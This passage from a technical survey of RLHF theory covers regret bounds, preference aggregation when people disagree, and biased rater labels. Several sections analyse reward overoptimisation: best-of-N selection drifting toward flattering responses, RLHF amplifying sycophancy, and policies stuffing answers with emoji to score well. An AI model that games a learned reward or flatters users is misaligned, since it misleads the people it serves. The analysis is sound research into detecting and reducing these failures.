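More data can shrink the first term but not the second. If the comparator always gives a response with 1% probability under the reference policy, or draws from the best 1% of that policy's output, the KL divergence is $\log100\approx4.6$. At $\beta=0.1$, the second term then adds 0.46 to the bound. The actual loss in the table is only 0.004, but if the reward gap were 0.46 instead of 1, the zero-regret policy would give the better response half the time and lose 0.23, so the second term can't be much smaller in general.

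A developer who cares about plain reward has to lower $\beta$ as the data grow, which loses the fast rate. In the offline bound, the first term is $SAC^*/(\beta n)$ and the second is proportional to $\beta$. Their sum is smallest when $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$, up to logarithms, and the plain regret is then of that order too. This is the ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ rate, and the best $\beta$ lies where the fast regime ends. Online, the optimistic bound of $d_E/\beta$ returns to order $\sqrt{d_ET}$ in the same way.

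The greedy bound is much worse. Its average over $T$ rounds is small only if $e^{2/\beta}$ is smaller than $T$, which requires $\beta$ to be above $2/\log T$. With a comparator at 1% probability and a million rounds, the second term alone is then at least 0.67. Squaring the number of rounds to a trillion only halves that minimum, to 0.33.

### Certifying an improvement

Penalised regret is more useful for comparing the trained policy with the reference policy. The reference policy pays no penalty and the trained policy pays one that is never negative, so

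$$J(\hat\pi;x)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}};x)\;\ge\;\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}};x)-\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi;x).$$

Training provably raises the true reward once the trained policy's penalised regret is below the reference policy's (last column of the table). The fast rate helps most when the reference policy's penalised regret is tiny. With the bounds of Ji and colleagues and all constants set to 1, certifying some improvement at $\beta=1$ takes about 760 ratings, compared with 108,000 at a $1/\sqrt n$ rate. But this inequality can certify a gain of at most 0.007 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.2$ it can certify up to 0.17, and the two rates need almost the same amount of data, about 3,500 and 4,100 ratings.

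These theorems also rest on an assumption that conflicts with the usual reason for the penalty. Developers penalise distance from the reference policy largely because they don't trust the learned reward far from it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues mention policies that fill their answers with bold words or emoji to score well with the reward model. (Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward can defeat the penalty's protection.) Yet the fast rates assume that the true reward is among the candidate functions, so the learned reward converges to it and the penalty eventually has no errors to protect against. Under that assumption, a fixed $\beta$ makes sense only if closeness to the reference policy is valuable in itself, for instance because it keeps the answers varied. If closeness is only a safeguard, the theorems measure progress towards a target that the developer would abandon once the reward could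 be trusted.

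## What is being maximised when people disagree?

When people disagree, the response with the highest fitted reward wins most often against the other responses in the data, but it may not be the one that serves people best on average. If each person answers only one question, no method can reliably find the response with the highest average utility, though some can limit how far their choice falls below it. Other methods make no assumption about utility and guarantee only that no other policy would win more than half of its comparisons against the policy they produce.

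### A majority with little at stake

So far, everyone's choices have depended on a single true reward. Here, each user has their own *utility* for each response, between 0 and 1. A user who values two responses at $u$ and $v$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(s(u-v))$, where $s$ is the *choice sharpness*. (Papers on this subject usually write $\beta$ for $s$, but that $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Each user therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $s$ times their utility.

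Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. With $s=10$, the majority picks A 88% of the time and the minority almost always picks B. A therefore wins about 53% of comparisons, and a reward fitted to them ranks A above B. But B has the higher average utility, at 0.40 compared with $0.6\times0.2=0.12$ for A.

Collecting more comparisons only measures the 53% more precisely. A reference policy that chooses between A and B by a coin flip has an average utility of 0.26, so selecting by the fitted reward cuts average utility by more than half. This happens even though coverage is perfect and the fitted reward predicts the pooled choices exactly, because choice probabilities level off as the stakes grow. The minority has five times as much at stake per person as the majority, but its choices are only slightly more consistent.

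### What the fitted reward ranks by

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with unlimited data, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is a response's average probability of beating another response. This corresponds to the voting rule of the same name. The theorem assumes that the compared pairs are drawn uniformly and that the reward can take any value on each response.

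At the maximum-likelihood fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The predicted number is the sum of $\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))$ over opponents $y'$, which is larger for responses with a higher $\hat r$. Ranking responses by fitted reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

The Borda count depends on which other responses are in the comparison. Suppose 70% of users rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. A beats both B and C by 70 to 30, and B always beats C. On average, A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A has the highest fitted reward. Now add a near-copy of C. A still wins 70%, but B's average rises to 77% because it always beats both C and the near-copy. B now has the highest fitted reward, although A still beats every other response head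 to head.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Borda voting can fail to elect a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in direct comparison. When the options are a language model's responses, the ones it writes most often count more, as if each had been entered several times. A response can therefore get a high reward by reliably beating the model's usual output, even if most people prefer some other response to it.

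Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, even when users disagree, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. This result fails when one response matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, because most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content.

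The same analysis applies when one dataset mixes two sets of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons were labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on all the data.

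They then fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number, and ranked responses by a low quantile of that distribution. Their best version reduced the 25% to 13%, but accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This is a kind of pessimism, but it penalises responses with conflicting labels, whereas the methods described earlier penalise responses with little data.

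### One answer per person cannot reveal the average

Replacing Bradley–Terry fitting with another method can't solve the problem if each user answers only once. In the first example's population, a randomly chosen user picks A 53% of the time. The same is true in a population where everybody values A at 0.011 more than B. A dataset with one answer per user therefore has the same distribution in both cases, even though B is much better on average in the first population and A is slightly better in the second.

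Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility of policy $\pi$ over all users. The *distortion* of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

$$\frac{\max_{\pi}U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the method produces from unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the first example, the ratio for the fitted reward is $0.40/0.12\approx3.3$.

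Their lower bound uses many responses, one of which is special. A small minority values the special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at some small $\epsilon$. The size of the minority is chosen so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons against every other. With $s=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the minority is 4.8% of users. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, and the others have 0.0095. The data are fair coin flips whichever response is special, so a method can only guess, and with enough responses it almost always guesses wrong. The ratio approaches

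$$\rho(s)=\frac{s/4}{\sigma(s)-\frac12}=\frac s2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is close to $s/2$ when choices are sharp. The numerator $s/4$ is the slope of the choice probability when a user is nearly indifferent, and the denominator is the average slope over the whole range of utilities. The loss comes entirely from the difference between these two slopes.

Because distortion is a ratio, it depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the first example changes no choices and leaves B ahead by 0.28, but reduces the ratio from 3.3 to 1.45. Distortion is most meaningful when zero has a natural interpretation, such as a useless response. A bound on distortion also doesn't guarantee an improvement on the reference policy. If the best average utility is 0.40, a distortion of 2 guarantees an average of only 0.20, which is less than the 0.26 from the coin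 flip.

### Nash learning reaches the lower bound

*Nash learning from human feedback* skips the reward and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is exactly $\rho(s)$, the best possible with one comparison per user. The main step is an inequality for any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma\big(s(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac s4\,u-\big(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\big)v .$$

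The inequality replaces the choice probability with a linear function of the two utilities, so it still holds after averaging over users. Let $u$ be the utility of the Nash policy's response and $v$ that of the response from $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against $\pi^*$, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. This gives $\frac s4U(\hat\pi)\ge(\sigma(s)-\frac12)U(\pi^*)$, which is the claimed ratio.

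Reward-based training without a KL constraint always gives the Borda winner. The guarantee for it applies the same inequality twice, so its upper bound is $\rho(s)^2$. Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that it is worse than Nash learning at every sharpness. DPO is equivalent to reward-based training in this setting. Their formulas give:

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of reward-based training |
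|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

Gölz and colleagues regard the middle row as realistic and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. Distortion is worse when users choose more sharply, even though they make fewer mistakes. Random mistakes are useful because users make them more often when they care less, so the data contain some information about how strong preferences are.

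Nash learning doesn't help in the first example, though. A beats B, so the policy that no other policy beats always gives A. Its ratio of 3.3 is within the guarantee of 5.

### A KL constraint can make things much worse

Gölz and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, and compare the result with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its distortion of $\rho(s)$ at any limit, because the proof above holds for any such set of policies. The distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in $s$.

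A version of their example with $s=10$ has three responses:

| Response | Utility to 99.9% of users | Utility to 0.1% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Suppose $c$ appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Then nearly all the data on $a$ and $b$ comes from comparisons with $c$, which they almost always lose. Because of the tiny minority, $b$ beats $c$ 0.10% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ only 0.06% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks $b$ above $a$.

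This wouldn't matter if the policy could return $c$. But suppose the reference policy almost never writes $c$ and splits its probability equally between $a$ and $b$. A KL limit of $\log2$ lets training move all the probability to either $a$ or $b$, but hardly any to $c$. Reward-based training moves it to $b$, whose average utility is a hundredth of $a$'s. Nash learning moves it to $a$, because it uses the direct comparisons, in which $a$ beats $b$ 73% of the time.

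If the two responses in a comparison are sampled in a correlated way, as when a platform deliberately pairs certain responses, the distortion of reward-based training has no upper limit, even at a fixed sharpness. The exponential result requires the comparison data to differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy, the case most offline guarantees assume. The known lower bound in that case is the one without a constraint, so reward-based training may do much better than the exponential result suggests.

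### Asking each person more than once

If one person compared the same two responses many times, the share of times they chose one would show how strongly they preferred it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that language models can be ranked by average utility if each user repeats a comparison on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ times, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. In general, no method can do this with fewer repetitions.

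The obvious method is to estimate each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood within the allowed range and average the estimates. It needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions. For a user whose true difference is the largest possible, the estimate can only err downwards, so it is biased, and averaging over more users does not remove the bias.

If A wins $W$ of a user's $d$ comparisons, one of their better methods estimates the difference as $(H_W-H_{d-W})/s$, where $H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$ and $H_0=0$. The average of this estimate is the sum of the first $d$ terms of an infinite series for the true difference, so the bias shrinks exponentially with $d$. In the first example, the method still ranks A above B with up to seven comparisons per user, however many users take part, but ranks B first with eight or more.

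The logarithm hides a dependence on sharpness, which Aiyer and Shao treat as a constant. At $s=10$, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 would have to compare them thousands of times before this method estimated the difference to within 10%. The theory also assumes that a user's repeated answers are independent, but a person who remembers their last answer will probably repeat it. Real datasets are collected very differently. For example, a dataset collected by January 2024 on LM Arena, a public site for comparing models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user, and they were not repeated judgements of the same pair.

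### Giving different groups different answers

A developer who knows something about each user can give different users different responses. In the first example, giving each camp its favourite response yields an average utility of $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times1=0.52$, which is higher than any single response can achieve.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to groups. Before training, the developer lists groups that may overlap, such as students, nurses and people over 60. The algorithm uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, the policy's distortion is at most $\rho(s)$ within every group at once, compared with the best fixed policy for that group. Training a separate policy for each combination of groups would also work, but 20 groups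 can have about a million combinations. The number of comparisons in the new bound grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. Let $D$ be the average utility that members would gain if each got their own favourite response instead of the group's best fixed policy. The group's average utility is then at most $(\rho(s)-1)D$ below that of its best fixed policy, apart from sampling error. At $s=4.6$ and $D=0.05$, this bound is 0.07. It is zero if all members have the same favourite and the KL limit allows a policy that always gives that response.

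If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case factor is still $\rho(s)$. Sampling error also matters, because the theorem concerns a single prompt. With $s=4.6$, no KL constraint, 16 candidate responses and ten groups, the smallest with 10% of users, a million comparisons on that prompt leave an error of up to 0.16 in the smallest group's average utility, at 95% confidence. The error was much smaller in a test with human ratings of four coffees. With one simulated comparison per person, the new algorithm's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

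### Guarantees without any reward

The definition of distortion still requires each user to have numerical utilities. A weaker assumption is that, on a given prompt, a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with some probability $P(y\succ y')$. These probabilities may form a cycle. For example, suppose 20% of users rank three responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time.

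No reward can reproduce this cycle. A fitted reward ranks C highest because C wins 60% of its comparisons on average, although most people prefer B to C. If a policy always gives the same response, a majority prefers another one, whichever response it gives.

A random policy can avoid this. If it gives A with probability 20%, B with 60% and C with 20%, it wins half its comparisons against each response, and therefore against any mixture of them. Dudík and colleagues named such a policy a *von Neumann winner*. One always exists, because choosing a policy to win comparisons is a symmetric game between two players, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each player can guarantee winning at least half the comparisons on average by randomising. Nash learning is a way to find this policy. If some response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always gives that response. Adding a copy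 of a response gives opponents no new way to beat the von Neumann winner, so it avoids the Borda count's problem with copies.

Dudík and colleagues compare policies by their results averaged over prompts, so their von Neumann winner can lose badly on one kind of prompt and make up for it on others.

Without a true reward there is no best reward to fall short of, so theorists replace regret by the *duality gap*:

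$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi_1}P(\pi_1\succ\pi)-\min_{\pi_2}P(\pi\succ\pi_2)=2\max_{\pi_1}\Big[P(\pi_1\succ\pi)-\tfrac12\Big].$$

The two forms are equal because one policy's wins are the other's losses. The gap is zero for a von Neumann winner. In the cycle, always giving C has a gap of 0.2 because B beats it 60% of the time. If users have utilities, a policy with gap $g$ has an average utility of at least $U(\pi^*)/\rho(s)-2g/s$, by the argument for Nash learning. But in the first example, always giving A has a gap of zero and always giving B has a gap of 0.06, so the measure ranks A above B even though A's average utility is less than a third of B's.

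### Bounds on the gap from training

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove a bound for learning from a fixed dataset. They assume a finite class $\mathcal P$ of candidate preference functions that contains the true one, and apply a KL penalty to both players. Their method is pessimistic like that of Zhu and colleagues, but uses preference functions instead of reward weights. It keeps every function in $\mathcal P$ that is close to the fitted one on the data. It then scores each policy by its lowest penalised win rate over all opponents and all the functions kept, and returns the policy with the highest score.

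With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result falls short of the equilibrium by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}$$

against its strongest opponent, where the duality gap, also with KL penalties, is at most twice the shortfall. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and *any* opponent. This is a stronger requirement than single-policy coverage. If some opponent's responses are missing from the data, nothing rules out that people would prefer them.

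Ye and colleagues doubt that fixed datasets can meet this condition. They cite training runs in which the average ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the original's exceeded $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. If $C$ were that large, the bound would fall below one half only after trillions of comparisons. They therefore turn to online learning, in which a second policy generates competing responses that help the main policy learn.

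They also give a practical reason to drop the reward. Two models were trained from the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same data. The one trained to compare two responses directly picked the better one in 94.8% of reasoning tests, against 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry reward model. On chat and safety tests, the two scored within two percentage points of each other. This supports direct comparison as a way to judge responses, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because the reasoning tests concern mathematics and code.

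Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model that can represent cycles with features of single responses:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mu\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a known increasing function such as the logistic, and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. In two dimensions, with features drawn as arrows, the expression inside $\mu$ is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two arrows. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next.

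Lee and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, the gap is at most proportional to the square of the error in $\Theta$. The same effect makes penalised regret shrink quickly when there is a true reward, and they show that any strongly convex penalty produces it, not only KL. If the available responses vary enough in every direction of feature space, a greedy learner's total gap grows only like $(\log T)^2$ over $T$ rounds. The bound also contains a factor of $d^4$, where $d$ is the number of features. For $d=100$, that factor is 100 million, and their alternative bound of order $d^2\sqrt T$ guarantees an average gap below one half only after about 400 million rounds, even with its other constants set to 1.

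### Choosing among samples without a reward

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses a Nash equilibrium to select responses. Its Best-of-Nash method draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and uses a learned preference model to compare every pair. It then computes the equilibrium among the $N$ candidates by linear programming and samples one using the equilibrium probabilities. With 1,000 candidates, this requires about 500,000 pairwise comparisons, while best-of-$N$ requires 1,000 scores.

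Let $\varepsilon$ be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and let $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ be the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. If $N\ge4\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log(2/\varepsilon)$, the duality gap is at most $3\,\varepsilon\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}$. A faster method, which replaces linear programming with repeated small updates, has a gap of at most $5\,\varepsilon\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}$. Hosseini and colleagues construct problems on which every method has a gap of at least a constant times $\varepsilon\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}$.

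With a reward, the corresponding lower bound is proportional to the square root of the coverage coefficient. Here it is proportional to the coefficient itself, because a comparison involves two responses, and both the selected policy and its opponent may often produce responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

The coefficient is also much larger, at least 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response. For ten equally likely responses it is 10, and an error of 0.01 gives a useful bound of 0.3. For free text, the coefficient is so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

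Best-of-Nash can still overoptimise, even though the bound does not grow with $N$. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, but the preference model prefers it to everything else. Whenever such a response is among the candidates, it is the equilibrium, and the method always returns it. In the published tests on three preference datasets, both methods substantially improved on the base model, and on summarisation they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. These results show that equilibrium selection can work, but the bound does not help predict when it will.

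### What an individual user can expect

If a random user compares a response from an exact von Neumann winner with one from any other fixed policy, the user will prefer the von Neumann winner's response at least half the time on average. Because this is an average over users, some users may nearly always prefer the winner's response while others almost never do. In the first example, the 40% who need B always get A, although almost all of them would choose B, and the guarantee would still hold if A were dangerous to them.

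Randomising doesn't protect them either. The policy mixes responses to avoid being beaten by a majority, and it uses the same proportions for everyone. In the cycle, a user who ranks C last still gets it one time in five. When one response beats all the others by even a small margin, as A does, the policy always chooses it.

The group guarantee comes closer to what such a user needs, but only if the developer has named a suitable group in advance and can tell who belongs to it. For the minority in the first example, knowing who belongs to the group raises their utility from 0 to almost 1 with enough data. Collecting more anonymous comparisons could not do this, no matter how many were added.

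## What if the comparisons are systematically wrong?

More comparisons can't correct a mistake that most raters share. As the data grows, the learned reward converges to the one implied by the raters' choices, and any difference between that and the true reward stays in every regret bound. Extra assumptions, such as that only a few labels are false or that developers know what raters failed to notice, can restore a guarantee, but they can't be checked from the comparisons alone.

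### Noise averages out and bias stays

If raters click the wrong button 20% of the time, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 64% of its comparisons instead of 73%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but the better response still ranks first, and more data make that ranking more certain.

Now suppose raters have a weakness for flattery. On some prompt, 10% of the reference policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 0.7. Another 5% flatter the user. They are worth 0.5, but raters choose as if they were worth 0.8. The rest are worth 0.5, and raters judge them correctly. With enough comparisons, the learned reward matches the raters' values exactly, and best-of-$N$ gives these results:

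| $N$ | Returns a good response | Returns a flattering response | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The true reward peaks at $N=10$ and is below the reference policy's from $N=45$ onwards. Small errors in the learned reward produced the same pattern earlier, but collecting more labels might have removed those errors. Here the learned reward already predicts raters' choices as well as any reward could, so testing it on fresh comparisons would not reveal the problem.

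To see what happens to the regret bounds, write $r_R$ for the reward that raters act on and split the error in two:

$$\hat r-r^*=(\hat r-r_R)+(r_R-r^*).$$

The statistical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of comparisons $n$, but the bias doesn't depend on $n$. In the example, the bias has a root-mean-square size of $b\approx0.065$. If the statistical error is 0.01, the total error is at most 0.075, and collecting 100 times as many comparisons lowers that bound only to 0.066.

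The best bound for selection methods was of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\varepsilon$. With unlimited data, only the bias remains in $\varepsilon$, and a comparator that returns only good responses has $\mathcal C=10$, so $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\varepsilon=0.21$. This is larger than the room for improvement, $0.7-0.52=0.18$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Cautious selection still helps. With many candidates, the chi-squared rule reaches a true reward of 0.61 at $\beta=0.035$, and drawing from the top 15% by learned reward gives 0.63. But a developer can't find these settings from the raters' labels. At $\beta=0.005$ the chi-squared rule returns only flattery, and so does drawing from the top 5%.

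### Errors of equal size can do unequal damage

The bounds use only the average size of the error, but the error's effect also depends on which responses it changes. The next table shows the same error of 0.3 applied to different groups, each making up 5% of responses. In every row except the first, the root-mean-square error is 0.065. The last column uses the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$.

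| What raters get wrong | True reward, best-of-10 | True reward, best-of-100 | True reward, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| They overrate flattering responses | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| They underrate some ordinary responses | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| They overrate half of the good responses | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Underrating responses that selection would reject anyway does no harm. Overrating good responses even helps under a KL penalty, because it makes the policy favour them more strongly.

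*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves results of this kind for policy-gradient training, which changes a model's probabilities step by step. Responses with a mediocre learned reward can gain probability during training and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives such responses a low score can therefore speed up learning. Overrating a bad response can slow learning even if its score is too low for the model to end up favoring it.

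So regret can be high even when the average error is low, and it doesn't always increase with the error. To guarantee low regret, a developer needs either the coverage condition from the earlier bounds or knowledge of where the errors are.

The damage can be worse when a task has several steps. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), raters favour a step because of what it leads to, and the fitted reward assigns value to the step itself. In a three-state example, one state has a reward of −1 per step but gives access to a state with a large reward. With one choice of numbers, the best policy averages a reward of 2.25 per step, while the policy that maximises the fitted reward averages −1. This failure applies to conversations and longer tasks, not to single-response bandits, which have no intermediate steps.

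### When selection makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Let $p$ be the reference policy's rate of agreement on a prompt that contains a false belief. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the rate changes by exactly

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

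where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses, $m_0$ is its average over the others, and $Z$ is its average over all responses. (They write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) Agreement therefore increases whenever $m_1>m_0$. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief has $p(1-p)$ close to zero and changes little unless the penalty is very weak.

In the flattery example, the formula raises the share of flattering responses from 5% to 39% with $\beta=0.1$, and to 99% with a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.02$.

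Under a strong penalty, only the average learned reward of each group matters. As selection gets stronger, the highest scores count for more, and the effect of selection can reverse. Suppose 90% of responses correct the user and have a learned reward of 1, 9% agree clumsily and score 0, and 1% agree charmingly and score 2. Best-of-2 lowers the rate of agreement from 10% to 3%, so a test under mild selection would be reassuring, but best-of-100 raises the rate to 63%.

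To trace the bias back to raters, Shapira and colleagues take pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response and compute $B$, the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the agreeing responses have the higher average learned reward if and only if $B>0$. This result nearly restates the model, in which the log-odds of choosing one response over the other equal the difference in their rewards.

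A second theorem allows for choices that no reward fits exactly. If the fitted choice probabilities are off by $e$ on average over these pairs, and all probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the gap in average reward is at least

$$B-\frac{e}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on every such pair, $B$ is 0.41. With $\delta=0.1$, the theorem guarantees the bias in the learned reward only if the average misfit is below about 3.6 percentage points.

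Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-$N$ then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. These results support the link from learned reward to behaviour, but they don't test the link from raters to learned reward, because a reward model could also favour agreement by failing to recognise a correct answer.

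They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may share the mistake. If so, using separate labelers would reduce the bias.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the learned reward of responses that agree with a false belief in the prompt. They prove that when $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ is positive, using it as the penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. In the flattery example, applying this method to flattery at $\beta=0.1$ gives a penalty of 0.25, which keeps flattery at 5% and raises the true reward from 0.56 to 0.59. As the developer lowers $\beta$, recalculating the penalty each time, the true reward approaches 0.69.

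This requires detecting when a response agrees with the user and knowing that the user is wrong. Developers can do both for training questions with documented answers. Doing so is much harder when the claim is contested, or when a response endorses a belief by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector makes errors, and that training against it may exploit those errors.

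### Labels can't show that raters are wrong

The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies raters who are biased on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts. It compares two possible worlds with opposite true rewards on those prompts. A label favours the truly better response with probability $\frac12+\epsilon$ in one world and $\frac12-\epsilon$ in the other. The paper proves a lower bound on regret that falls exponentially with the number of labels. It also claims that a "calibration oracle", which flags the affected prompts, is enough to learn the right answers.

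The second claim doesn't follow from these definitions when there are two responses. Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$, A is better in the first world, and B is better in the second. In the first world, labels favour A 60% of the time. In the second, they favour B 40% of the time, so they also favour A 60% of the time. The two worlds produce identical data, even if the prompts are flagged.

The correct lower bound is therefore much stronger than the published one. If the stakes are equal in both worlds, every method loses at least half of the stakes in one of them, however many labels it collects. With $\alpha=5\%$ and 1,000 labels, the published bound guarantees a loss of only 0.4% of the stakes.

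To escape this, a developer needs some evidence whose direction is trustworthy, such as answers checked against a reliable source. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) analyses one such approach, which combines AI labels with a set of human labels and uses the human labels to correct the AI's bias. Part of the remaining error is the error in the AI's evaluations multiplied by the error in the estimated probabilities with which the human-labelled responses were generated. This product can be negligible even if each error shrinks fairly slowly, and the method then estimates preferences more precisely than human labels alone would.

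The correction makes the AI labels agree with the human ones, so it helps only if the human labels are right. In the flattery example, it would recover the raters' value of 0.8.

### A limited number of false labels

Developers may have more to go on if the false labels come from a small group, such as saboteurs or careless annotators. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary see each pair of responses and the honest label, and then flip up to $C$ labels over $T$ rounds. For linear rewards with $d$ features, their algorithm has regret of order

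$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\gamma}$$

up to logarithms, where $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the choice probability. They construct problems on which no algorithm can do better. For the logistic function, a refined algorithm removes $1/\gamma$ from the $\sqrt T$ term but not from the term with $C$, because the adversary can strike where the slope is small.

The algorithm gives each comparison a weight of at most 1 and reduces the weight of comparisons in directions with little other data. False labels can do the most damage there, as the single unlucky label did in the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues. The weights prevent any single label from moving the estimate far. Like MaxInP, the algorithm favours uncertain pairs.

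The developer has to choose a tolerance $\bar C$ in advance. If at most $\bar C$ labels are false, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. If more are false, the theorem gives only the trivial bound that regret grows no faster than $T$. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ does not worsen the rate, but for a million comparisons it covers only 1,000 false labels.

A shared bias easily exceeds that. In the flattery example, the raters' preference for flattery changes the win rate of flattering responses by only about 7.5 percentage points. If the comparisons use random pairs from the reference policy, an adversary could produce the same data by flipping 0.7% of honest labels. That is about 7,000 flips per million labels, and the number of flips grows in proportion to $T$. With 100 features, the term $dC$ contributes 0.7 per round before dividing by $\gamma$, although true rewards in the example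 differ by at most 0.2.

Raters might improve with experience. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that the size of their errors in round $t$ is at most of order $t^{\rho-1}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so the errors over $T$ rounds add up to at most order $T^\rho$. With $\rho=\frac12$, the limit on the error in round 10,000 is a hundredth of the limit in the first round. Even though the errors shrink, the paper proves a lower bound on regret of the same order as for arbitrary corruption. The assumption still matters, because if $\rho$ is below 1 the average error per round goes to zero. It therefore fits raters who are learning an unfamiliar task better than raters who consistently prefer flattering responses.

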